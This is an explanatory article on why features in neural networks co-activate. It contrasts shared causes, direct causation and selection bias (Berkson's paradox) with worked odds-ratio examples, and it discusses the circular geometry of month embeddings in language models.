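# Selection versus causation as explanations for correlated features in neural networks

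## How two features can come to fire together

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and how. Much of this work breaks the network's internal activity down into features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog". Researchers who catalogue a network's features find that many of them tend to be active on the same inputs. For example, a feature for legal language may be active on many of the same documents as a feature for very long sentences.

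Such a link can have several explanations. One feature may cause the other. Both may follow from a third thing, as legal language and long sentences would if both came from the document being a contract. Or the two properties may have been unrelated until someone assembled the dataset using a rule that depended on both to decide which documents to keep. This last explanation is selection, and it is easy to overlook because the dataset contains no rejected documents to compare with the ones that were kept. (The method of measurement can also create a link, as a later section explains.) A researcher who settles on the wrong explanation will misread what the network does and may try to fix the wrong thing.

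### Features and the tools for finding them

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers treat as a vector. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) formulates the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that this vector is roughly a sum of fixed directions, one per feature, each multiplied by the feature's value on that input. So a feature is usually a direction, and it "fires" on inputs where its value is clearly above zero.

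A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must therefore let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. In the definition that Prieto and colleagues use, every feature's direction overlaps with at least one other, and some decoder can still recover each feature's value almost completely.

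Researchers have to find the directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector. In the version that *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on how many numbers are not zero. An SAE latent is one encoder output together with its decoder direction. Each latent is only a candidate for a feature. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found latents that blend several correlated features when the SAE has the wrong level of sparsity.

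Researchers use two interventions with these tools, steering and ablation. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the network runs. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) writes this as X + λd, where X is the activations, d is the direction and λ is the strength. A common variant instead clamps the feature's value to a chosen number. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution so that the researcher can see what changes in the output.

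### Three things that go by the name of correlation

Calling two SAE latents correlated could mean that they fire on the same inputs, have similar directions, or have similar effects on the output. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) give a formula for each meaning. Here h_j(x) is the activation of latent j on input x, and d_j is its direction, scaled to length one.

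- Similarity of direction is the cosine of the angle between d_j and d_k.
- Similarity of activation is the average of h_j × h_k over inputs, divided by the square root of (average of h_j² × average of h_k²).
- Similarity of effect compares what happens to the output when one ablates j with what happens when one ablates k. It is the average inner product of the two changes, scaled so that identical effects give 1 and opposite effects give −1.

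Similarity in direction does not determine whether two SAE latents fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two constructions. In the first, all activations lie along a single direction, and one latent fires when the value is at most 2 while the other fires when it is larger. The latents have exactly the same direction but never fire together. In the second, two directions at right angles always carry the same value, so the two latents for them always fire together. The SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly in both constructions, so poor training does not explain the mismatch.

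A feature's effect on the output depends on the later layers. If those layers act as a fixed linear map, the similarity between two features' effects equals the similarity between their activations multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the map is applied. SAE latents that never fire on the same input therefore have an effect similarity of zero, whatever their directions. The map can also drastically change the angle between directions. Suppose two directions share a large component that the later layers ignore and differ in a small component that they use, positive in one and negative in the other. If the small component is a tenth the size of the large one, the cosine between the original directions is about 0.98, but their effects on the output are exactly opposite.

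Those examples are constructed, but researchers run into the same gaps in practice. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high cosine similarity between two features is not evidence that they are active on the same tokens or that one changes the other. It also notes that two features with low cosine similarity to a third can still jointly activate it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts features by whether they mainly track the input or mainly affect the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) collects earlier experiments in which the effect of steering a feature varied between inputs, sometimes went against the intended direction, and did not follow from the contexts in which the feature fires.

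The question of selection versus causation is primarily about why features fire together. It also bears on their directions, because a network may place features that fire together in similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues found in small models of text. From here on, co-activation means that two features are active on the same input more often than they would be if they were independent. The following table, for two invented features A and B, is the running example. It assumes, for simplicity, that the network detects both features without error, so the table holds for both the documents and the activations.

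| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 10% | 10% |
| A absent | 10% | 70% |

Features A and B each occur in 20% of documents. If they were independent, both would occur together in 4% of documents, but they occur together in 10%. The odds ratio measures this excess. It is the share of documents with both features times the share with neither, divided by the product of the shares with only A and only B. Here that is (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.10) = 7. The odds of finding B are 1 to 1 where A is present and 1 to 7 where A is absent. An odds ratio of 1 means the features are independent, and a value below 1 means they occur together less often than they would if they were independent.

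The choice of measure matters. If "present" counts as 1 and "absent" as 0, the activation similarity defined above is 0.5 for this table. It is also 0.5 for two independent features that each occur in half of all documents. Such a measure mixes how common two features are with how strongly they depend on each other, and only the dependence needs a causal explanation.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Three small graphs matter most here.

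In a fork, A ← C → B, a shared cause C, which statisticians also call a confounder, influences both features. A fork could have produced the running table. Suppose C is present in 40% of documents, and in those documents A and B each occur with probability 0.5, independently of each other. Neither occurs without C. Out of 1,000 documents, the 400 with C then split into 100 with both features, 100 with only A, 100 with only B and 100 with neither. The other 600 also have neither, bringing that count to 700, so all four counts match the table. Among the 400 documents with C, the odds ratio is 1, so the correlation disappears when an analyst holds C fixed.

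In the graph A → B, feature A directly causes feature B. A may also affect B through an intermediate step, called a mediator, as in A → M → B. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the path through a mediator is part of A's influence on B, so M is not a confounder. The running table could also arise from A causing B. Suppose A occurs with probability 0.2, and B occurs with probability 0.5 when A is present and 0.125 when it is absent. Then both occur in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of documents, B alone in 0.8 × 0.125 = 10%, A alone in 10%, and neither in 70%. Because the table is symmetric, the same numbers also work for B → A.

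The remaining graph is the collider, A → S ← B, in which both features influence a third variable. A and B are independent in the full population but can become dependent when someone fixes the value of S. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, borrow an example about a party with 100 guests. Half ate tainted sandwiches and ten had already caught the flu. The two were unrelated, so five guests had the flu and also ate the sandwiches. Suppose that either the sandwiches or the flu always causes a fever. Among the feverish guests, everyone who skipped the sandwiches had the flu, but only one in ten of those who ate them did. A doctor who sees only feverish guests might conclude that tainted food protects against flu. This is usually called explaining away, because once one cause accounts for the fever, there is less reason to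 suspect the other.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, an overview for medical researchers, explains that an analyst can be misled by failing to condition on a confounder, the common cause in a fork, or by conditioning on a collider. Every document in a dataset has passed its selection rule, so if A and B both influence selection, computing a correlation on the dataset automatically conditions on a collider. The rule doesn't have to use A or B directly. It can select documents by a score that both features influence.

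### Berkson's hospital

The classic case comes from medicine, where the statistician Joseph Berkson worried about associations between diseases that researchers had found in hospital records. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, compared this practice with laboratory work. An experimenter divides the animals into groups before applying the treatment, whereas with hospital records, the diseases and admissions have all happened before anyone draws up a table. The two tables look alike but may need different interpretations.

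Nguyen and colleagues reproduce one of his cases. In a population of ten million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. The diseases are independent, so 3,000 people have both and the odds ratio is 1. The hospital admits 0.93% of the people with both diseases, 0.56% of those with only diabetes, 0.45% of those with only cholecystitis and 0.41% of those with neither. It then has 28 patients with both, 548 with only diabetes, 1,326 with only cholecystitis and 39,036 with neither. Among these patients, the odds ratio is 1.5. About 4.9% of the diabetic patients have cholecystitis, compared with 3.3% of the other patients. In the whole population, the rate is 3% for diabetics and non-diabetics.

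Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, a correlation between independent variables that appears only because of selection on something both influence. It also occurs in real data. *Admission rate bias*, an entry in the Catalog of Bias, describes a test that David Sackett published in 1979. Using interviews with random samples of the general population, he found essentially no association between respiratory disease and disorders of the locomotor system, with an odds ratio of 1.06. Among the people in those samples who had been in hospital during the previous six months, the odds ratio was 4.06.

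### Reichenbach's principle, with selection added

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the principle of the common cause in 1956. As usually stated, the principle is that if two variables are dependent, then one causes the other, they share a cause, or some combination of these holds. The party and the hospital are both counterexamples. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, observe that the principle holds only if one rules out hidden selection, an assumption that people often leave unstated. Their extended version adds selection as another possible explanation, either alone or combined with the others.

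Their proof uses structural causal models, in which an equation determines each variable from its causes and random noise. They define an operation that converts a model with an explicit selection step into an ordinary model without one, valid for the selected cases. Where selection has made two variables dependent, the new model's graph has a double-headed arrow between them, a symbol that earlier theory had used for a hidden shared cause. If a graph of this kind contains only two variables and no edge between them, the variables must be independent. Two dependent variables must therefore have at least one edge between them, and each type of edge corresponds to one of the listed explanations.

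Suppose a car starts only if its battery is charged and its starter works, and that each fails in 10% of cars, independently. A mechanic sees only cars that failed to start. About 47% of these have just a flat battery, 47% have just a broken starter and 5% have both. Every car in her garage with a charged battery therefore has a broken starter, though the two are unrelated in the whole fleet. If she charges every battery, about 47% of her cars will start, while the same treatment across the whole fleet would leave 90% able to start. A model that includes the dependence predicts the results of her repairs correctly, even if she has never considered how the cars reached her, and even though charging a battery has no effect on the starter.

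The drawback of this convenience is that the graph of the selected cases uses the same double-headed arrow for a hidden shared cause and for hidden selection. An analyst who finds this arrow between A and B learns only that they depend on each other without either causing the other.

The principle concerns dependence in the underlying distribution, but a finite sample can show a correlation by chance. Tens of thousands of SAE latents form hundreds of millions of pairs, so some will correlate by chance. The converse of the principle does not hold, because selection can cancel the correlation from a real causal link as well as create a correlation where no link exists. Two features that look independent in a dataset may therefore be strongly connected outside it.

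### How much correlation a filter can create

For yes-or-no features, the effect of selection has an exact and rather simple form. Let p11 be the share of documents in the full population with both features, p10 the share with only A, p01 the share with only B, and p00 the share with neither. Let s11, s10, s01 and s00 be the chances that a filter keeps a document of each kind. After filtering, the share with both features is p11 × s11 / K, where K is the overall fraction of documents kept, and the other shares change in the same way. Put these into the odds ratio:

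(p11 s11 / K × p00 s00 / K) / (p10 s10 / K × p01 s01 / K)

Every K cancels. The rest separates into a part that depends only on the population and a part that depends only on the filter:

odds ratio among kept documents = population odds ratio × (s11 × s00) / (s10 × s01)

*The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) gives a short proof of this relation, which epidemiologists had long known. Berkson's unrounded admission rates give a factor of 1.5, and since the population odds ratio is 1, the whole association in the files comes from admissions. The factor does not depend on how common the diseases are, which is a good reason to prefer the odds ratio here. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ratio of plain probabilities has no such simple formula.

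The factor equals 1 when each feature multiplies a document's chance of being kept by the same amount whether or not the other is present. A filter can therefore depend heavily on both A and B without changing their odds ratio among the documents it keeps. The odds ratio changes only if having both features changes a document's chance of being kept by more or less than the two separate effects multiplied together. An example is a filter that keeps every document with neither feature and one in seven of those with exactly one, where we vary only the share it keeps of documents with both.

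| Chance of keeping a document with both | Factor on the odds ratio | Independent features then look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 | 7 | positively correlated |
| 1 in 49 | 1 | independent |
| 1 in 343 | 1/7 | negatively correlated |

All three filters select against both A and B. Popular accounts of Berkson's paradox, in which selection makes two good qualities look negatively correlated, cover only the negative case. Jiang and Ding give conditions that determine the direction of the bias. If both features change the chance of selection in the same direction, and having both adds no more to that chance than the sum of their separate effects, the odds ratio among the kept cases is at or below the true one. The fever example meets both conditions. Berkson's hospital example meets the first but not the second, since having both diseases raises the chance of admission by more than the sum of their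 separate effects, and it produces a positive correlation.

An association in real data can reverse in the same way when only the comparison group changes. Catalog of Bias describes two comparisons from a hospital study of malaria and salmonella infection in children. When the researchers compared salmonella cases with uninfected children, malaria looked protective, with an odds ratio of 0.4. When they compared salmonella cases with children who had a different bacterial infection, malaria looked like a risk factor, with an odds ratio of 1.9.

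Filtering can also create a false association among the discarded documents, though researchers seldom have them. With the filter in the middle row of the table, the kept documents show no distortion, but every discarded document has at least one of the two features, so the odds ratio among the discards is 0. Nguyen and colleagues show that if two independent variables both influence selection, there must be a false association among the kept items, the discarded items, or both.

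Gkatzionis and colleagues write the logarithm of the chance of selection as a constant, plus a term for each variable, plus δ times the product of the variables. For yes-or-no outcomes, selection shifts the logarithm of the odds ratio by exactly δ. For a continuous outcome with normally distributed noise, it shifts the regression slope by δ times the variance of the noise. SAE latents have graded activations that are mostly zero, which does not fit the assumption of normal noise, so the exact amount will not transfer, but the shift probably still depends on the interaction between the variables. A common remedy for selection is to give more weight to the kinds of cases that the filter tended to discard. If analysts estimate those weights with a simple model that omits the interaction, some of the bias remains.

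### The same table from a filter

Selection is a third way to produce the table in the running example. Suppose that A and B are independent and each is present in half of all documents. Out of 2,800 documents, 700 have both features, 700 have only A, 700 have only B and 700 have neither. A filter keeps all the documents with neither feature and one in seven of the rest. That leaves 100 documents in each of the first three groups and 700 in the last, which matches the table. The formula gives the same odds ratio as the table: 1 × (1/7 × 1) / (1/7 × 1/7) = 7.

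So a shared cause, a direct cause and a filter can each reproduce the table exactly, and no amount of similar data would favour one over the others. Mixtures can fit too. For example, a shared cause that gives an odds ratio of 3.5 in the population, followed by a filter that doubles it, also gives 7.

An experimenter could distinguish the histories by adding A to every document, or deleting it from every document, with a method that changes nothing else directly, and then counting how often B occurs.

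| History | B after adding A everywhere | B after removing A everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 20% | 20% |
| Direct cause, A → B | 50% | 12.5% |
| Selection, edits made after the filter | 20% | 20% |
| Selection, edits made before the filter | 50% | 12.5% |

In the last row, the experimenter edits the raw documents before the filter runs, so the edits change which documents survive. Adding A everywhere leaves 1,400 documents with both features and 1,400 with only A. The filter keeps 200 of each, so half the survivors have B. Removing A everywhere leaves 1,400 with only B, of which 200 survive, and 1,400 with neither, all of which survive, so one survivor in eight has B. Direct causation would give the same numbers, but here A has no influence on B. Chen and colleagues warn that intervening and then selecting generally gives a different answer from selecting and then intervening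 when the intervention changes something that influences selection. For a language model, this is the difference between editing the raw text before the developer's filters run and editing the filtered text used for training.

Steering changes the network's activations, not the documents. If the arrows describe the network's own computation, steering A should raise B in the direct-cause history and leave B unchanged in the other two, though a network trained on correlated data may have learned its own connection between the features.

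## The shared-cause explanation

The names of the months are the best-studied case in which a shared cause seems to link features. "December", "January", "Christmas" and "ski" tend to appear in the same texts, probably because the time of year a text concerns influences the writer's choice of words, not because any one of these words causes the others. The causal graph is a fork in which one hidden variable, the time of year, has an arrow to every seasonal word. Language models represent the months in a circle in calendar order, which seems to reflect that variable.

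For this explanation to hold, the season has to produce the co-occurrences in the text, and the co-occurrences have to produce the arrangement of directions in the network. Researchers understand the second step better because they can train small networks on known data and see how the directions are arranged.

### How co-occurrence shapes directions

Prieto and colleagues built their small text models so that each feature, the presence of a particular word, would be known in advance and wouldn't have to be found with an SAE. They took Wikipedia text, kept the 10,000 most frequent words after discarding common ones such as prepositions, and turned each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into a list of 10,000 yes-or-no entries, one for each word. This gave 1,621,198 training samples. An autoencoder then compressed each list into m numbers, where m was a few hundred or a thousand,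 and rebuilt the list from them.

Let f_i be 1 if word i is present and 0 if not, and let w_i be the direction that the network gives to word i. The rebuilt value for word i is

ReLU( |w_i|² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i )

where the sum runs over all the other words, b_i is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The term |w_i|² f_i is the signal, the word's own contribution to its reconstruction. The sum is the interference, which the other words in the sample add because their directions overlap with w_i.

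Earlier work on superposition treated interference as noise. That makes sense for independent features, because the presence of one carries no information about another, so overlap only adds errors. The network does best to keep the overlaps small and use a negative b_i to push the remaining interference below zero. But overlap can help when features are correlated. A sample that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a push from "December" towards "Christmas" is often correct.

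Prieto and colleagues derive the ideal case for an autoencoder without the ReLU. If all the variation in the data fits into m dimensions, the reconstruction is perfect, and the interference on word i equals (1 − |w_i|²) f_i, with each feature measured from its average. A fifth of the reconstruction of a word with |w_i|² = 0.2 would come from the word itself, and the rest from the words that usually appear with it.

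Real text only approximates this, but the trained networks do rely on co-occurring words to rebuild a word. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network rebuilt it as 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", interference from words such as "December" brought the value closer to 1. "Beatles" was a more extreme case. The network could barely rebuild it alone but explained more than half of its variance in context. When the co-occurring words appeared without the word itself, the negative constant and the ReLU mostly prevented a false positive.

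Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours this solution. Storing 10,000 words separately requires |w_i|² to be about 1 for each word, for a sum of about 10,000. Projecting the words onto m shared dimensions reduces the sum to m, which is 200 in the smallest of these text models. A tight bottleneck also favours sharing, because the network has no room to store the words separately. As expected, words clustered by meaning at m = 200. The clusters weakened by m = 800 and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

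The pattern disappears when a network has enough dimensions. In a test with 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, an autoencoder with a ReLU placed the features in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 or more, it mostly paired them in opposite directions, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction. The correlations in the data were the same in every case.

If the data determine the arrangement, networks that start from different random weights should arrive at the same one. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tests this with small networks that compress evidence about several classes and then pick the class with the most evidence. The researchers compared 45 pairs of training runs under each of three conditions. With independent inputs, the arrangement varied widely from run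 to run. Coupling the inputs in pairs made the arrangements more alike. They became nearly identical when the researchers made neighbouring classes active together by drawing a random phase for each sample.

They also measured how often an adversarial attack, a small change to the input that causes a wrong answer, still worked on the other network in a pair. The rate was 5% for independent inputs, 33% for paired inputs and 98% for inputs that shared a phase. Image classifiers also showed similar patterns of overlap between class directions from one training run to another, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across four datasets.

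This repetition is good evidence that the arrangement comes from the data rather than from chance in training, but it doesn't show why the data are correlated. The experimenters built in a shared cause, the random phase, but the network receives only the correlated inputs.

Stevinson and colleagues found that paired features ended up at right angles, whereas correlated words in the text models moved closer together. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A network that must identify which of two active classes has more evidence has to keep them apart, while an autoencoder can use one word to help predict another. Prieto and colleagues also point out that features correlated only in pairs leave too much separate variation for a few shared dimensions to capture. So the effect of co-activation on direction depends on the task and on how widely the correlation extends.

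### The circle of months

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical account of the circle. They start with word embeddings, simple language models that learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear together in a short window of text, and let P_i and P_j be their separate probabilities. The normalised co-occurrence matrix has the entries

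M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

An entry is 0 if the words are independent, positive if they appear together more often than they would by chance, and −2 if they never appear together. It is close to the logarithm of P_ij / (P_i P_j), a standard measure of association between words. For the two features in the running example, which occur together in 10% of documents instead of 4%, the entry would be about 0.86.

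Training a word embedding is approximately the same as looking for vectors whose inner products match this matrix. The resulting vectors can form a shape. Suppose, for example, that four words name the seasons, and the matrix entry is 1 for a word with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite seasons. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these inner products. They are the corners of a square, in calendar order, even though the order isn't explicit in the training data.

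For the months, Karkada and colleagues assume translation symmetry, meaning that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February then have the same entry as November and December. Matrices with this symmetry have a known solution, in which each coordinate of the vectors is a sine or cosine wave around the year. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between months, at a rate that depends on a constant σ, then the wave with n cycles per year has amplitude

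√( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

in the limit of many evenly spaced words. The amplitude shrinks as n grows, so the once-a-year wave dominates. Its sine and cosine are the two strongest coordinates, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. The twice-a-year wave bends the circle into a saddle, which earlier researchers had also seen in language models.

The researchers checked this on a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia with 2.72 billion words of text and a vocabulary of 25,000. The month entries came close to the assumed symmetry, and the embeddings formed the predicted circle. They then gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters, the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month. The model's activations at the last word formed the same circle. When they gave the model only the month names, "May" was out of place, presumably because it is also an ordinary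 verb, and adding the rest of the prompt mostly corrected this. The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute sizes, because the real matrix violates one of the theory's simplifying assumptions.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeats the month analysis on a Wikipedia sample of only 17 million words and measures the fit. Replacing each entry with the average for all pairs of months the same distance apart in the year explained 87% of the variation between entries. The predicted and actual positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels.

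The theory also extends to other symmetries, including some in music. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two chords appear near each other barely depends on the key, and it changes little when the harmony is turned upside down, which swaps major and minor chords. These symmetries predict an arrangement that contains the circle of fifths, and the learned chord vectors matched it with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. A hidden variable is a less obvious explanation here. The key of a piece could be a shared cause of its chords, but each chord also limits what a composer is likely to write next, which is closer to direct causation. The mathematics works in either case because it uses only the matrix.

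Networks can arrange features in a circle without correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, on data in which no two numbers were correlated, and it still arranged the numbers in circles. Another network learned to tell which of two American cities lies further north or west, and its vectors formed a map of the cities. Each network needed a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate for its computation. In the city network, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions for the cities' coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. The map does reflect a hidden variable in the world, the location of each city, but the network learned it through the answers it was trained to produce. A researcher who infers a shared cause from a shape therefore needs to check that the features co-activate.

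### Deleting the links between months

If the circle depends on texts that mention several months, removing the evidence of those texts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the co-occurrence matrix rather than the text, although they summarise the test as removing every sentence in which two months appear together. For every pair of months, they set P_ij to P_i P_j, the value for independent words, which makes all the month-to-month entries of M* zero. They then computed new embeddings from the edited matrix and examined the months' positions on their two strongest coordinates and the inner products between the month vectors.

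With 1,000 dimensions for the vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the correct order. (The researchers left "May" out when choosing the coordinates because of its other meaning.) The inner products also came close to the original month-to-month entries, even though the researchers had deleted those entries from the matrix before computing the embedding.

The arrangement of the months depends heavily on the number of dimensions. In the simplified theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words reproduces every entry of the matrix, including the zeros, so nothing would arrange the months. An embedding with fewer dimensions can keep only the strongest patterns. If one of these is a seasonal pattern that runs through the whole vocabulary, the months will follow it even though their own entries are zero.

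To find out which words carried the information, the researchers repeated the test with small vocabularies, again with the month-to-month entries at zero.

| Words in the matrix | Dimensions | Order of the months |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary of 25,000 | 1,000 | recovered |
| Full vocabulary of 25,000 | 25,000 | lost, according to the simplified theory |
| Months and 10 seasonal words | small | recovered |
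| Months and the 100 most seasonal words | small | recovered, with a very close fit |
| Months and the number words "one" to "seventeen" | small | not recovered |

For these smaller tests, the researchers measured the mismatch between the recovered and original arrangements after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. The mismatch fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of helper words. Words from the seasonal list helped more than random words, but random words helped too, which suggests that a weak seasonal signal is spread widely through the vocabulary. The result for the seasonal list is weaker evidence because the researchers ranked words as seasonal by comparing them with the months' own embeddings, so these words would be expected to contain information about the months. The number words are a useful control because they show that adding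 just any words is not enough.

Deleting real sentences would be a somewhat different test because it would also remove the other words in those sentences, and with them some of the links between "January" and "ski". It would also make month pairs rarer than chance, whereas the edit makes them exactly as common as chance. The result would probably be similar, since most mentions of a seasonal word occur without two months nearby, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The closest evidence Karkada and colleagues cite is a 2020 experiment on analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Chiang and colleagues deleted the sentences containing a pair of words from the analogy, and the embeddings could still complete it.

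### Why the circle survives

Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the time of year, t, is a hidden variable. Each seasonal word i has a date t_i when it is most common, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at zero, falls off on both sides and averages to zero over the year. The model also assumes that once t is known, the words are independent of each other, as in any fork.

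Averaging over the year gives the co-occurrence probability:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

Here K is the average over the year of the product g(u) × g(u + t_i − t_j). It depends only on the time between the two dates, so translation symmetry now follows from the hidden variable and is not a separate assumption. For example, if g is a cosine wave of height 0.8, each word is 80% more common than average at its peak and 80% less common half a year later. K is then a cosine wave of height 0.32, so two words with the same date appear together 32% more often than independent words would, and two words with dates half a year apart appear together 32% less often.

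The circle survives because the edit is small compared with the seasonal pattern. A pattern's eigenvalue measures its strength in the matrix and grows in proportion to the number of words that share the pattern, so a seasonal pattern shared by thousands of words has a very large eigenvalue. The edit sets only a 12 × 12 block of entries to zero, however large the vocabulary is. No entry of M* is larger than 2 in absolute value, so the edit can shift an eigenvalue by at most 24. With enough seasonal words, the gaps between the leading eigenvalues become much larger than 24, and standard matrix theorems then guarantee that the leading patterns barely change.

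Real words also differ in ways unrelated to the season. In an extended version of the model, words have yes-or-no attributes, such as plural or female, that affect co-occurrence independently of the date. The seasonal pattern and the attributes then occupy separate dimensions, and the circle remains.

The case for a shared cause is strongest here because one simple hidden variable explains why the matrix is symmetric, why the circle has its shape and order, and why the months can be recovered from other words. Direct promotion of "January" by "December" would explain at most the first two.

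### Hierarchies and hidden classes

The same approach works for concepts that form a tree. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". They found that the average entry of M* falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the tree. In their example of a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve gives about 0.57 for words one step apart ("bird" and "animal"), 0.17 for words two steps apart ("bird" and "fish"), and 0.01 for words four steps apart ("bird" and "flower").

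They prove that if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance in this way, the strongest patterns in the matrix divide an idealised tree from coarse to fine. The leading pattern has the same sign for every word. The next one separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Because the tree is symmetric, swapping its two halves leaves all the distances unchanged, so the matrix has patterns that are positive on one half and negative on the other. Contrasts between larger branches are stronger because they involve more words. Nava and Wyart found this ordering in word embeddings and in the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B.

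These results strengthen the link from co-occurrence to directions, but they provide less evidence about why the words co-occur. The theory takes it as given that neighbours in the tree appear together, rather than deriving this from a hidden variable. A text's topic could be the shared cause, since an article about wildlife will mention both birds and fish. The words' meanings could also explain the co-occurrence. Every owl is a bird, so a feature for owls and a feature for birds will be active together in any dataset that includes owls, whatever its topics.

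Hidden classes are a more general way to express a shared cause. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) works with image classifiers that first identify concepts a person can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict a label from those concepts. Standard versions treat the concepts as independent given the image. Park's model assigns each image a probability of belonging to each of several hidden classes, and treats the concepts as independent only within a class.

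The paper illustrates this with earrings and necklaces. Three in four people with earrings wear a necklace, compared with one in four people without earrings, which is an odds ratio of 9. Among people who are dressed up, three in four wear a necklace whether or not they wear earrings, so the odds ratio is 1. Earrings and necklaces are correlated because both are signs of the same hidden class, being dressed up, not because wearing earrings causes anyone to wear a necklace.

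On a dataset of bird photographs, the hidden-class model identified 96.1% of concepts correctly, compared with 95.2% for a standard model that treats concepts as independent. Its advantage was much larger in predicting whole combinations of concepts. The average penalty for assigning a low probability to the true combination was 1.2, compared with 16.6 for the standard model and 9.2 for the best other model that accounts for dependence. When a user corrects one concept, the model updates its probabilities for the hidden classes and through them its predictions for the other concepts.

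That success is weaker evidence for a real shared cause than it seems. As Park notes, a model of this kind with enough hidden classes can represent any joint distribution of yes-or-no concepts. It could therefore fit concepts that cause each other or that a filter has linked. A good fit with a few classes that match something recognisable, such as formal dress, is more persuasive than a good fit with hundreds, but it still only describes the correlations. A user's correction doesn't test causation either, because it gives the model information about the image without changing the image.

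### Could a filter have made the circle?

The theory of the circle takes the co-occurrence matrix as given. If two collections of text have the same matrix, word embeddings trained on them will have the same geometry, even if the seasons produced one matrix and a selection rule produced the other. The circle alone is therefore not evidence for a shared cause over selection.

The deletion test narrows the possible explanations. A developer's filter might, for example, have kept an unusual number of calendars and timetables, which list the months in order. Such a filter would have linked the months to each other but not to "ski" or "beach", so resetting the month-to-month entries would have removed its effect. The reset would also have removed the effect of direct causation between month names, such as the habit of writing "February" after "January". The information that restores the circle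 must therefore come from the months' links with other words.

A filter that acts on all those words at once would pass the test. In the cosine example above, suppose instead that the seasons have no influence on writing and that each document consists of two words chosen independently. A filter keeps every pair whose words have the same date, 76% of pairs with dates three months apart, and 52% of pairs with dates six months apart, with the rates in between also proportional to 1 + K. The surviving pairs have exactly the same co-occurrence probabilities as the hidden-variable model. Their matrix is therefore identical, and so are the circle and the results of resetting the month-to-month entries.

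The same construction works for longer documents. If we start with documents whose words are independent and keep each one with a probability proportional to how many times more likely it is under the seasonal model than under the independent one, the remaining documents follow the seasonal model exactly. As in the running example, no test that only edits or re-analyses the resulting text can show whether it came from this selection or directly from the seasonal model.

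For the months, though, such a filter is implausible, because it would need a date for every seasonal word and would have to favour documents in which those dates agree. We also know from outside the data that people ski in winter and write about it then, so the shared cause would exist even if nobody had collected a dataset.

The shape of the pattern counts against ordinary filters as well. Suppose words are independent and a filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a document, and keeps or discards the document based on the total. If many words contribute and each weight is small, the logarithm of the odds ratio that the filter creates between two words is roughly proportional to the product of their weights. This arranges words along a single line, from those that raise the score to those that lower it. A circle needs at least two dimensions, so a single score of this kind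 could not produce one from independent words.

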